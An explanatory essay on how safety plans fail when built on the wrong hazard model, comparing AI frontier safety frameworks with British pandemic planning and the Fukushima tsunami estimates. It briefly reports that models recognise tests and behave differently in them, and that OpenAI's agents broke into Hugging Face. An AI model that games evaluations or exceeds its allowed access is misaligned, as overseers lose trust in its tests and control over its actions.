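# When AI safety frameworks and emergency plans are built for the wrong hazard, and how organizations find out

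## What a safety plan assumes about the hazard

A safety plan sets out what an organization will do about a danger. Governments write such plans for pandemics and floods, nuclear operators write them for earthquakes and equipment failures, and since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have written them for their own products. Each plan relies on a description of the danger's source, how it reaches people, its size, its speed and where it arises. This description is the plan's hazard model, which AI companies call a threat model. Planners can seldom check it against a real event, because the events they care about most are rare or have never happened. A plan can therefore pass every drill and still fail in a real emergency because the hazard model was wrong in one important respect.

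### From hazard model to safeguard

Suppose the engineers of a river town know of one danger, flooding after rain in the hills. The highest level in a century of records is four metres, so they build a wall five metres high along the old town. They also fix a gauge to a bridge some way upstream and write a rule that a crew closes the gates in the wall when the gauge reads three metres.

Almost any safety plan contains the same chain of elements, starting with a hazard model, such as a river swollen by rain upstream. Engineers use the model to make planning assumptions, which are statements about the hazard that they take as true when they choose safeguards. Some of these assumptions are parameters, which can take different values, such as the height of the flood or the hours it needs to travel from the bridge to the town. The parameters determine the thresholds that trigger the safeguards.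 In this example, the gates close when the river passes three metres on the gauge. The last element is coverage, the set of places and situations to which the safeguards apply. Here, a wall protects the old town but not the fields.

An error early in this chain affects every later step, and good work on those steps will not correct it. A crew can practise until it closes every gate in ten minutes without anyone learning whether four metres was the right figure. Some assumptions also matter more than others. If the flood arrives in eight hours instead of ten, the crew has less time, but the plan can still work. If the water does not come from the river at all, the wall is useless. "The water comes from the river" is therefore a load-bearing assumption, meaning that if it is false, the plan is ineffective, not just less efficient.

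### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose the town floods anyway. Perhaps the river rose to six metres. In that case, the engineers planned for the right hazard but underestimated its size, and a higher wall would have saved the town. Underestimating the flood's speed is the same kind of error. A four-metre flood that arrives in an hour may reach the gates before the crew does.

A cloudburst over the town itself is a different kind of hazard. The flood wall doesn't help, however high it is, and may do harm by trapping rain that would otherwise run off into the river.

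Or the flood reached exactly the four metres in the plan, but the town had grown and built a new district beyond the end of the wall. The engineers had planned for the right hazard at the right size, but the wall did not protect the new district.

The remaining kind, in which the measure no longer tracks the hazard, is harder to notice. Some years after the engineers finished the wall, the county dug a drainage canal that joins the river below the bridge. The wall is still high enough and long enough, but the gauge now reads two and a half metres while the water in town passes four, so the crew, following its rule, leaves the gates open.

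A town that misjudges which of these happened may pay for a higher wall when it needed pumps or a second gauge. All four have counterparts in AI. A model's skill at breaking into computers may exceed the level its developer prepared for. Harm may come by a route that none of the developer's risk categories describes. Safeguards may cover the public product but not internal use, in which employees run the same model for research or testing before any release. And a test may stop separating dangerous models from safe ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls a benchmark "saturated" when many models score near the top of it, and warns that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them. Later sections cover each of the four, starting with a different kind of hazard.

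### Wrong model, poor execution or bad luck

When a town floods, the engineers may have misjudged the river, or the gate crew may have failed to operate the gates. In most cases, we can tell which kind of failure occurred by asking whether the plan would have worked if fully carried out. If it would have, the fault lies in the execution, and the engineers can keep their description of the hazard.

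*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) makes the same division in a scheme for grading AI companies' plans. It defines effectiveness as the degree to which a plan would, "if adhered to", keep risks at an acceptable level, and it grades adherence separately. A company could follow its plan scrupulously and still earn a poor mark for effectiveness. To judge effectiveness, graders look for a causal pathway, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that leads from the threat models through the thresholds and tests to the promised result. The rubric also grades robustness, because some threat models may be incorrect and some tests may miss dangerous abilities. A robust plan has safety margins and overlapping safeguards, and its owners test it against worst cases and revise it.

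Even if the plan would have failed when fully carried out, the cause may still have been bad luck. Suppose the engineers designed the wall for everything short of a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and the town knowingly accepted the remaining risk because a higher wall cost too much. The chance of at least one such flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, so one overtopping is weak evidence against the 1% estimate. Two in ten years would be much stronger evidence. If the estimate were right and the years were independent, that would happen about 0.4% of the time, so the engineers should suspect their estimate before they attribute the floods to bad luck.

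AI developers have no comparable series of disasters to count. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports that risk estimates in nuclear engineering often rest on the historical failure rates of components, while those for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and any numbers tend to come from experts' judgement. So anyone deciding whether an event was bad luck or a sign of a wrong hazard model has to rely largely on what the planners wrote down beforehand, particularly whether they named the event as a risk they accepted or never considered it.

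The test also works only if the plan is specific enough for an outsider to say what carrying it out in full would have meant. Many AI plans are not that specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the plans of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best plan scored 34% and the median was 18%. One reason was wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" around major decisions, including whether to pause development. After an accident under such a plan, the company could argue that it had done everything it promised, and a critic would struggle to prove otherwise. The scores measure whether the documents contain commitments, not whether a company has the right hazard in mind or does more in practice than it has written down.

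### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Developers give these frameworks different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework.

Most of these frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, then the developer applies stronger safeguards. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological, chemical or similar weapons, then the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. The attraction is that a company can commit now to measures against an ability that no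 model yet has, without having to put them in place before it needs them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from a hazard model. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to take such a path. Its testers also set an earlier "alert threshold" so that the company learns a model is approaching a critical level before it gets there. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer judges whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough for release or more training. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a separate threshold.

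The link between capability and harm is often the weakest part of a framework's reasoning. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed that many frameworks do not explicitly connect the capabilities they track to real-world effects. A flood-wall plan with the same gap would set a rule for when the gauge at the bridge reads three metres, without calculating what water at that level would do to the town.

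In practice the "if" often turns on doubt. On August 7, 2026 the developer OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the upper of two tiers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at the lower tier, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release; a model at the Critical tier needs them while development is still under way. OpenAI had not established that Astra possessed such abilities, only that its tests and outside experts' assessments left the possibility open. Eleven days later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework itself. (The breach was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing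 AI models.)

### Which risks, which companies, which laws

Four domains recur in AI safety frameworks. Three concern what a model could help people do, or do itself at their direction: make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and automate AI research, which could speed up all the other dangers. The fourth is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it.

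Companies do not give these four threats equal attention. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that helped originate the idea of such policies, lists the threats that each of twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, and nearly as many covered cyberattacks. Six included automated AI research. Only three listed loss of control or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as a separate category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since added a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

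Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to produce one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each framework covers, at most, the models of the company that wrote it, so large gaps remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found no published framework at the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

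These documents began as voluntary promises, and some laws now require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also names New York's RAISE Act as a law that built on company frameworks. These legal duties have led companies to write additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents.

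According to Stelling and colleagues, the Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a fine gives a company a reason to follow its framework, but much less reason to check whether the framework addresses the right hazard.

### Why planners have to choose

No framework covers every danger, and one that tried would be of little use. A threshold has to refer to something specific that testers can look for, and a safeguard has to block a particular route to harm. A town that decided to protect itself against "water" would still have to decide whether to pay for a wall or for pumps. Somebody has to choose which hazards to prepare for and at what level, based on values and money as well as evidence.

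The Frontier Model Forum describes four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools already offer, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way it could happen, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. OpenAI's list is similar but adds measurability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense, since a threshold is useless if nobody can test it, but it also means that even a serious danger can stay off the main list because the tests for it are poor.

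Developers must also choose a baseline for measuring a model's danger. A developer can compare its model with the world in a fixed year, which keeps the standard steady but may leave a careful company behind less careful rivals. It can instead measure how much danger the model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this second method allows "risk creep," in which a series of releases, each adding too little danger to cross a threshold, can together add a great deal.

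Preparing for more also has drawbacks, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* tells graders to allow for the possibility that they outweigh the benefits of extra robustness. Google says it weighs safeguards in proportion to the expected impact of a risk, "balancing safety with innovation". A company has to strike some balance between the two, though people can dispute where.

A company that chooses which hazards to plan for is harder to defend if it has no method for finding the ones it left out. Some developers look for these, for instance by studying how people use released models or consulting experts in fields outside the current list. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

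## A different kind of hazard: British pandemic planning before COVID-19

At the start of 2020, the British government had a single pandemic strategy, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011). The department had written it for influenza but thought it could be adapted to another infectious disease, such as SARS, a severe respiratory illness caused by a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also adopted the strategy. When another coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers dropped the strategy almost at once. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, a step for which no plan existed.

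The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", much as the engineers in the river town built a wall when the danger was rain falling on the town itself. The UK had planned for influenza, and little of that plan carried over to COVID-19, even though both are respiratory infections that can fill hospitals and keep large numbers of people off work. The reason lies in what the planners had assumed about influenza.

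### The hazard model of 2011

The planners based their reasonable worst-case scenario, the British government's term for the most severe version of a risk that planners are told to prepare for, on the influenza outbreaks of the twentieth century. In this scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, in one or more waves of 15 weeks, and up to 2.5% of the sick would die if no treatment worked. The department asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks and perhaps half of them within three weeks. These numbers justified plans for overfull hospitals, for deciding which patients got intensive care, for mortuaries, and for workplaces with up to a fifth of their staff away on a given day.

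None of the figures accounted for anything the government might do to reduce them. The planners explained, correctly, that nobody could know in advance how well drugs, hygiene or hospital care would work. The scenario was also used to give a rough idea of how pandemic influenza compared with other risks to the country, according to a note of a March 2011 meeting by SPI-M (2011), the government's influenza modelling group. An epidemic that nobody tries to slow is a sensible choice for that comparison, but a poor basis for choosing safeguards because it doesn't show what they could change.

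The 2011 strategy corrected an earlier one. In the 2000s British planners had worried mainly about H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. But the 2009 pandemic was swine flu, which was mild for most people. The department then added plans for milder pandemics and put more weight on a proportionate response. These changes addressed severity, which had just surprised the department, but it described its approach as not substantially different from that of 2007.

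The main argument against border controls was that influenza spreads too quickly. People usually fall ill two or three days after infection, and the planners expected small clusters of cases across the country within one to two weeks of the virus's arrival. They cited modelling in which a 90% cut in air travel delayed the peak by only one or two weeks, and a 99.9% cut by perhaps two months. In 2009 the virus had spread widely before anyone alerted the international authorities. The department therefore had no plans to close borders and saw no benefit in meeting planes or scanning passengers for fever.

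The plan relied heavily on medicines because some already existed for influenza. A vaccine against a new strain would take at least four to six months, too long to affect the first wave. Antiviral drugs were available sooner, and the government stockpiled two of them. Taken within two days of the first symptoms, they shortened the illness by half a day to a day and perhaps kept some patients out of hospital. The government also prepared a National Pandemic Flu Service, through which people would answer questions about their symptoms online or by telephone and send a friend to collect the drugs. They would not need a laboratory test, because the planners reasoned that in the middle of a pandemic most people with flu-like symptoms would have the pandemic strain. This was an efficient way to distribute a drug, but in early 2020 doctors had no such drug for COVID-19.

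The planners gave no figure for spread before symptoms. They assumed that adults would be infectious for up to five days from the onset of symptoms, and that some people with few or no symptoms might still pass on the virus. The Department of Health's *Scientific Summary of Pandemic Influenza & its Mitigation* (2011), which set out the evidence behind the strategy, listed the rate of infection without symptoms among the things scientists would have to find out during a pandemic. This gap made little difference to the planners' main advice, which was that sick people should stay at home, but it matters a great deal when judging whether such advice can stop an epidemic.

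The planners had decided that nothing could stop a new pandemic strain from spreading. Trying to halt one, the Department of Health wrote, "would be a waste of public health resources and capacity". The rest of the plan depended on this assumption, because if spread was inevitable, most restrictions would cost money and limit people's freedom for little gain. The government did not plan to stop mass gatherings, control public transport or stockpile face masks for the public. Healthy people were to carry on with their lives, and schools would generally stay open once the virus was established. The scientific summary cited models in which closing schools cut the peak by as much as half. But long closures would also take many health and care workers away from their jobs, so the department reserved them for a pandemic with a very high impact.

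### Testing to learn about the virus, not to stop it

The strategy did include testing, tracing and isolation, but only for the opening phases. When the first cases appeared, public health teams were to test suspected patients, look for other cases, ask them to isolate and give antivirals to close or vulnerable contacts. They hoped to slow the virus locally while they learned how dangerous it was and whom it harmed most. Once they found cases with no link to a known case, they would conclude the virus was spreading freely and turn to treating the sick. Laboratories would then test a sample of patients to track the epidemic.

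A country does not need many tests for this purpose. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England from 2012 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. When the agency spoke of a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease, it meant a few hundred cases. Hallett found that none of the four nations had a testing and tracing system it could scale up, and that officials had to build one from scratch during the pandemic.

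The department's scientists argued for giving up on containment because travellers would bring in many cases at once and, if the illness was mild, many infected people would never see a doctor. Even if contact tracers found these people, their symptoms would not meet the official definition for a laboratory test, so nobody would diagnose them or trace their contacts.

Part of this argument concerns influenza itself, and the rest concerns testing rules and capacity, which a government can change. The scientists partly acknowledged this when they wrote that "currently-available interventions" could not contain a pandemic. Eight months later, the strategy left out that qualification and said that halting the spread would not be possible. After that, planners had no reason to ask what other interventions would be needed or what they would cost.

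### How one parameter decides a strategy

A simple model shows how much can depend on the parameter for which the planners gave no figure. Suppose that health workers isolate people as soon as they fall ill. Let R0 be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody takes precautions, and let t be the share of those infections that happen before the case has symptoms. Isolation comes too late for these. Of the remaining infections it prevents a share e, its effectiveness. Each case then infects, on average,

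R = R0 × [t + (1 − t) × (1 − e)] = R0 × [1 − e × (1 − t)]

other people. The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Suppose a virus has R0 = 3 and isolation prevents 90% of the transmission that would occur after symptoms start (e = 0.9). If a tenth of transmission happens before symptoms (t = 0.1), R is 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.57, and a hundred cases fall to about six after five rounds of infection. If half happens before symptoms, R is 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.65, and a hundred cases grow to more than 1,200 over the same five rounds. The outbreak grows instead of shrinking once t passes about 26%.

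Better execution cannot make up the difference. With t at 0.5, even perfect isolation leaves R at 1.5. With t at 0.1, a system that prevents only three quarters of later infections brings R down to 0.98, just low enough to stop the growth. A government that expects the low value can reasonably spend money on isolation beds and on finding people with a fever. If it expects the high value, it has to reach people before they feel ill, by quarantining the contacts of known cases or testing people without symptoms. Otherwise, it has to isolate cases and also reduce contact across the whole population, by about 40% in this example.

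After SARS, Christophe Fraser, Steven Riley and colleagues developed this reasoning much further in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004). They found that the success of isolation and contact tracing depends as much on the share of transmission that occurs before clear symptoms appear, or comes from people who never develop them, as on R0. They concluded that these measures would control SARS and smallpox more easily than pandemic influenza. They also urged health authorities to measure this share early in any new outbreak, and pointed out that contact tracing is one way to do it.

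The simple formula omits contact tracing, and it omits people who never develop symptoms unless the infections they cause are counted in t. It treats e as fixed, although isolation works less well when there are too many cases for staff to handle. It uses an average, while in real outbreaks a few people may infect many others and most infect hardly anyone. It also doesn't show how fast the epidemic moves, which determines how long tracers have to find a contact. Whether the outbreak shrinks depends on R0 as well as t. With R0 at 1.5 instead of 3, it shrinks even if half of transmission comes before symptoms. The numbers here illustrate the logic and are not estimates for COVID-19.

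Still, the formula helps clarify the British argument against containment. Undiagnosed mild cases lower e, and a government can raise e by testing more people. Testing more of the sick does not reduce a high t. The planners treated the failure of containment as a fixed property of pandemics, so they did not ask whether the obstacle was a low e or a high t.

### Two scenarios with nothing between them

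Before 2020, the government's risk assessments, in which officials compare the dangers facing the country, covered a new infectious disease as well as influenza. Hallett set out the figures from three editions. "Casualties" here means people who suffer harm short of death.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: casualties | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: casualties |
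|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

The figure of 820,000 influenza deaths follows from the 2011 assumptions, since it is 2.5% of 32.8 million. The planners had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. By March 2024 the World Health Organization had counted just over 7 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide, though the true number is probably far higher.

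The figures for a new disease came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, in which the UK had one confirmed infection. In 2013 a government advisory committee had called a new respiratory outbreak likely, but warned that it could say nothing more about the likelihood or impact. The health department nevertheless based its scenario only on SARS. Hallett regards this as a significant error, because it led everyone who relied on the scenario to expect that an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza would stay small.

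Each scenario also included an assumption about whether people could stop the disease. Officials assumed that nobody could stop influenza, and in 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring a new disease under control. Nobody therefore had a reason to build a tracing system for tens of thousands of cases, because it would have been pointless against influenza and unnecessary against a new disease. No scenario described a disease that spreads nationwide but that a government can still slow.

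Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government unit in charge of the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. That is a fair argument against planning for a long list of diseases, but one intermediate scenario would have been enough to expose the gap. Hallett considers a coronavirus pandemic to have been foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease that caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. She is also not convinced that the government had a plan for the existing scenario. The risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS from 2008 to 2019, but the government did not produce one when the Inquiry asked for it.

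### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In 2016 officials rehearsed both kinds of outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February, was about MERS. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and whether Britain should compel people to isolate or ask them to. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, which included developing a diagnostic test and a plan for scaling it up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

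The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, never assigned these actions to anyone. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. It did not produce the paper on South Korea or plan for quarantine. By September 2016 it had put its work on quarantine in East Asia on hold because of its workload, and the work was still on hold in 2020. The association representing local councils, which would have had to help people in quarantine, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022.

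Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was far larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons acted out an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organizers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody could practise stopping it early. The scenario was therefore built on the strategy's main assumption, and the exercise could not have tested it.

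Cygnus did test the rest of the plan, and showed that Britain was also unprepared for the pandemic it expected. The report found that the health service, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough, and concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Afterwards ministers came close to questioning the assumption itself. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow the virus, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical measures to control transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month, but its work plan included none of the three ideas. The subcommittee never met again. The board did not meet between November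 2018 and November 2019, a period when the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete, and Hallett judges that it would have been late in any case.

She also found that nobody in the department or at Public Health England had put the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Participants in Alice had discussed measures for slowing a disease, while those in Cygnus had dealt with an outbreak on the scale of a pandemic.

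### The wrong pandemic or the wrong strategy

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that a "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He said the government had prepared to deal with the disastrous effects of a pandemic instead of preventing them. Jeremy Hunt, the previous health secretary, agreed. Neither is a neutral witness, since each had been responsible for the strategy and could have changed it. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He said the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

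Two hypothetical cases support Hancock's claim about which error did more damage. If the planners had added a coronavirus pandemic to their scenarios but still believed that nobody could stop the spread, they would have estimated hospital beds and burials for another disease, and Britain would still have had no mass testing. Had they kept to influenza but asked how to slow it down, they would have had to think about laboratories, keeping people at home and the economic cost, and most of that work would have been useful in 2020.

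But the planners had based the doctrine on the properties of influenza, such as its short incubation period and many mild cases, and they had drugs as an alternative to stopping its spread. For a disease like SARS, officials in the same department assumed that contact tracing would work. Their mistake was to apply a conclusion about influenza to pandemics in general, so the choice of disease and the acceptance of spread were hardly separate mistakes. Hallett lists both as flaws. Her phrase about the wrong pandemic is accurate but incomplete, and a reader who took only that from her report might conclude that the remedy was a separate plan for coronaviruses.

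She overstates when she writes that the strategy "did not consider mitigation or suppression". The Department of Health's scientific summary lists eleven measures that could mitigate a pandemic, including closing schools and restricting gatherings. The planners had considered the more drastic ones and mostly set them aside. In 2014 Public Health England updated the Department of Health's reviews of the evidence on antivirals, mass gatherings, face masks and school closures. But each review covered what works in an influenza pandemic, so new evidence could change the government's view of a measure without raising doubt about whether influenza was the right hazard to plan for. The strategy stayed the same until a new one replaced it in March 2026, as the government notes on its page *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011).

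Lack of capacity explains another part of the failure. Hospitals in England were full every winter and short of staff. Wormald said that the country never ran out of protective equipment but that individual places did. These weaknesses would have cost lives in an influenza pandemic too, as Cygnus had shown. They count as poor execution, because the planners had asked for extra capacity and had not got it. The lack of mass testing was a fault in the plan itself, which never called for it, although a more flexible agency might have expanded testing sooner even under the old strategy. Public Health England had discussed the limits of its laboratories with the government's modellers in January 2017 and thought it unlikely that it would turn to private ones. Hancock complained that it still refused to do so when the need was obvious.

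Parts of the influenza plan did fit COVID-19. In February and March 2020, officials drew up tables for the government's scientific advisers that compared the old assumptions with the latest estimates for the new virus, beginning with *Influenza vs COVID planning assumptions, 10 February 2020* (2020). The 3 March version, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020), gives the expected absence from work in the peak weeks as 17% to 20% of workers for pandemic influenza and 21% for COVID-19, so an employer who had prepared for influenza had roughly the right number. The plan was much less useful to a minister who had to decide whether to fight the spread.

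It remains uncertain whether Britain could have contained COVID-19 with a large testing and tracing system. South Korea and Taiwan had such systems early, but both also used quarantine, and Taiwan restricted travel early, so their results do not show what testing would have achieved by itself. The worked example gives another reason for caution, because isolating the sick is not enough if much of the transmission happens before symptoms. Hallett left the effectiveness of lockdowns and border controls to later parts of the Inquiry. The planners of 2011 could not have settled these questions, but they could have estimated what a serious attempt to slow a pandemic would require. Ministers had to make that estimate in 2020, while the virus was spreading.

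## The wrong size and the wrong sequence: Fukushima and Three Mile Island

British pandemic planners had left a whole type of outbreak out of their scenarios. Two of the best-documented nuclear accidents, by contrast, began with hazards that planners had already identified. Engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan expected tsunamis but underestimated the height of the wave. American regulators expected that a reactor might lose its cooling water, but the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania unfolded differently from the one they had prepared for.

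### The design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of accidents and loads that the plant must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Design-basis accident* defines the term as an accident that a facility must survive without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives examples, including a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden stopping of the largest pump that moves water through the core. For dangers from outside the plant, the design basis is usually a number, such as the height of a flood.

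Regulators use a design basis because engineers need a specific accident to design for. If the accident is a break in a particular pipe, an engineer can calculate how fast the water escapes, how hot the fuel becomes and how much water a pump must supply, and the regulator can check her answer against fixed limits. A design basis also limits what the plant must withstand, since a bigger earthquake is always conceivable. Planners often choose the worst accident of its type, reasoning that a plant able to survive the largest pipe break will survive smaller ones. That is true only if the smaller accidents differ from the largest just in severity.

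Regulators don't rely on the design basis alone. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several levels of protection. The first levels prevent faults, correct them and control accidents within the design basis. Later levels limit the damage from a severe accident and protect people outside the plant. Each level is supposed to work even if the one before it has failed, so the levels must not all depend on the same thing.

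### Forty-five years of tsunami estimates

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received permission for the first of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors in 1966. It took its design tsunami from a single event, the Chilean earthquake of 1960, which had sent a wave across the Pacific that reached 3.1 metres at a port 50 km south of the site. (This and the other heights for the site are measured from the port's reference level, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.)

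A nearer danger was the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another off the country's east coast. The records TEPCO used contained no large earthquake in the part of the trench facing the plant, so the company assumed there would be none. But those records went back only a few hundred years, while the IAEA notes that nuclear planners usually consider events that occur about once in 10,000 years. Planners in other countries compensated for short records by assuming an earthquake larger than any on record and placing it at the point nearest the plant. They also looked at earthquakes in similar places, which for Japan would have included the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964.

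The low estimate influenced how TEPCO built the plant. The natural ground was 30 to 35 metres high, but TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it, which reduced the cost of pumping seawater for cooling and put the foundations on firm rock. The company put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. Raising the estimate later would mean having to protect buildings that already stood on the lower ground.

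| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height of the water | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Built the plant |
| 2002 | Standard Japanese method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | Up to 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1–4; 15.7 m at the southern end of the site | Sought further study |
| 2008–2009 | Reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Sought further study |
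| 2009 | Standard method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pump motors |

In 2002, TEPCO used the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' standard method to run 145 simulations that varied the details of known earthquakes. The society's list of possible sources included none in the trench directly off Fukushima, so even thousands more simulations would not have tested the most important assumption, that there was no source there.

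A government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, disagreed with that assumption and held that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause at the plant. The Headquarters had not specified how the seabed would move, so the engineers took the source of an 1896 earthquake more than 100 km to the north and placed it off Fukushima in their calculation. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

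TEPCO's managers decided that the choice of earthquake needed review. In 2009 the electricity companies asked the engineers' society to do this, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection. The society and the working group were both still at work in March 2011. Meanwhile, TEPCO had protected the plant only against the 6.1-metre tsunami height calculated by the standard method, and the regulator had not pressed it to do more. TEPCO's reassessments were voluntary and never became part of the licence, so the official design basis was still 3.1 metres.

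### How one wave disabled many safeguards

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. The plant still needed power because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and pumps must carry that heat away.

About 40 minutes later the first wave arrived, 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and reached 14 to 15 metres. According to the IAEA, the plant then lost its safeguards in this order:

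1. The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore. Ten of the thirteen diesel generators relied on seawater for cooling and could no longer run for long.
2. It entered the buildings and flooded generators and electrical equipment on the lower floors. The other three generators used air for cooling and survived, but two of them were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was in a flooded basement. Only one, on higher ground at Unit 6, kept running.
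3. Units 1 to 5 therefore had no mains-type power. The plant's batteries were meant to bridge such a gap for eight hours, but in Units 1, 2 and 4 the flood disabled them within about 15 minutes.
4. Without batteries, the operators of Units 1 and 2 could not read the pressure or water level in their reactors. They had no instructions for losing both kinds of power at once.

Shortly before the wave, the operators of Unit 1 had closed the valves of its emergency cooling system, as a routine step to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. They took about two and a half hours to confirm that the valves were closed, and the system did not work when they tried to restart it. The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen from the damaged reactors caused explosions in three buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Units 5 and 6, which were already shut down for maintenance,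 escaped serious damage, partly because workers ran power to Unit 5 from the surviving generator.

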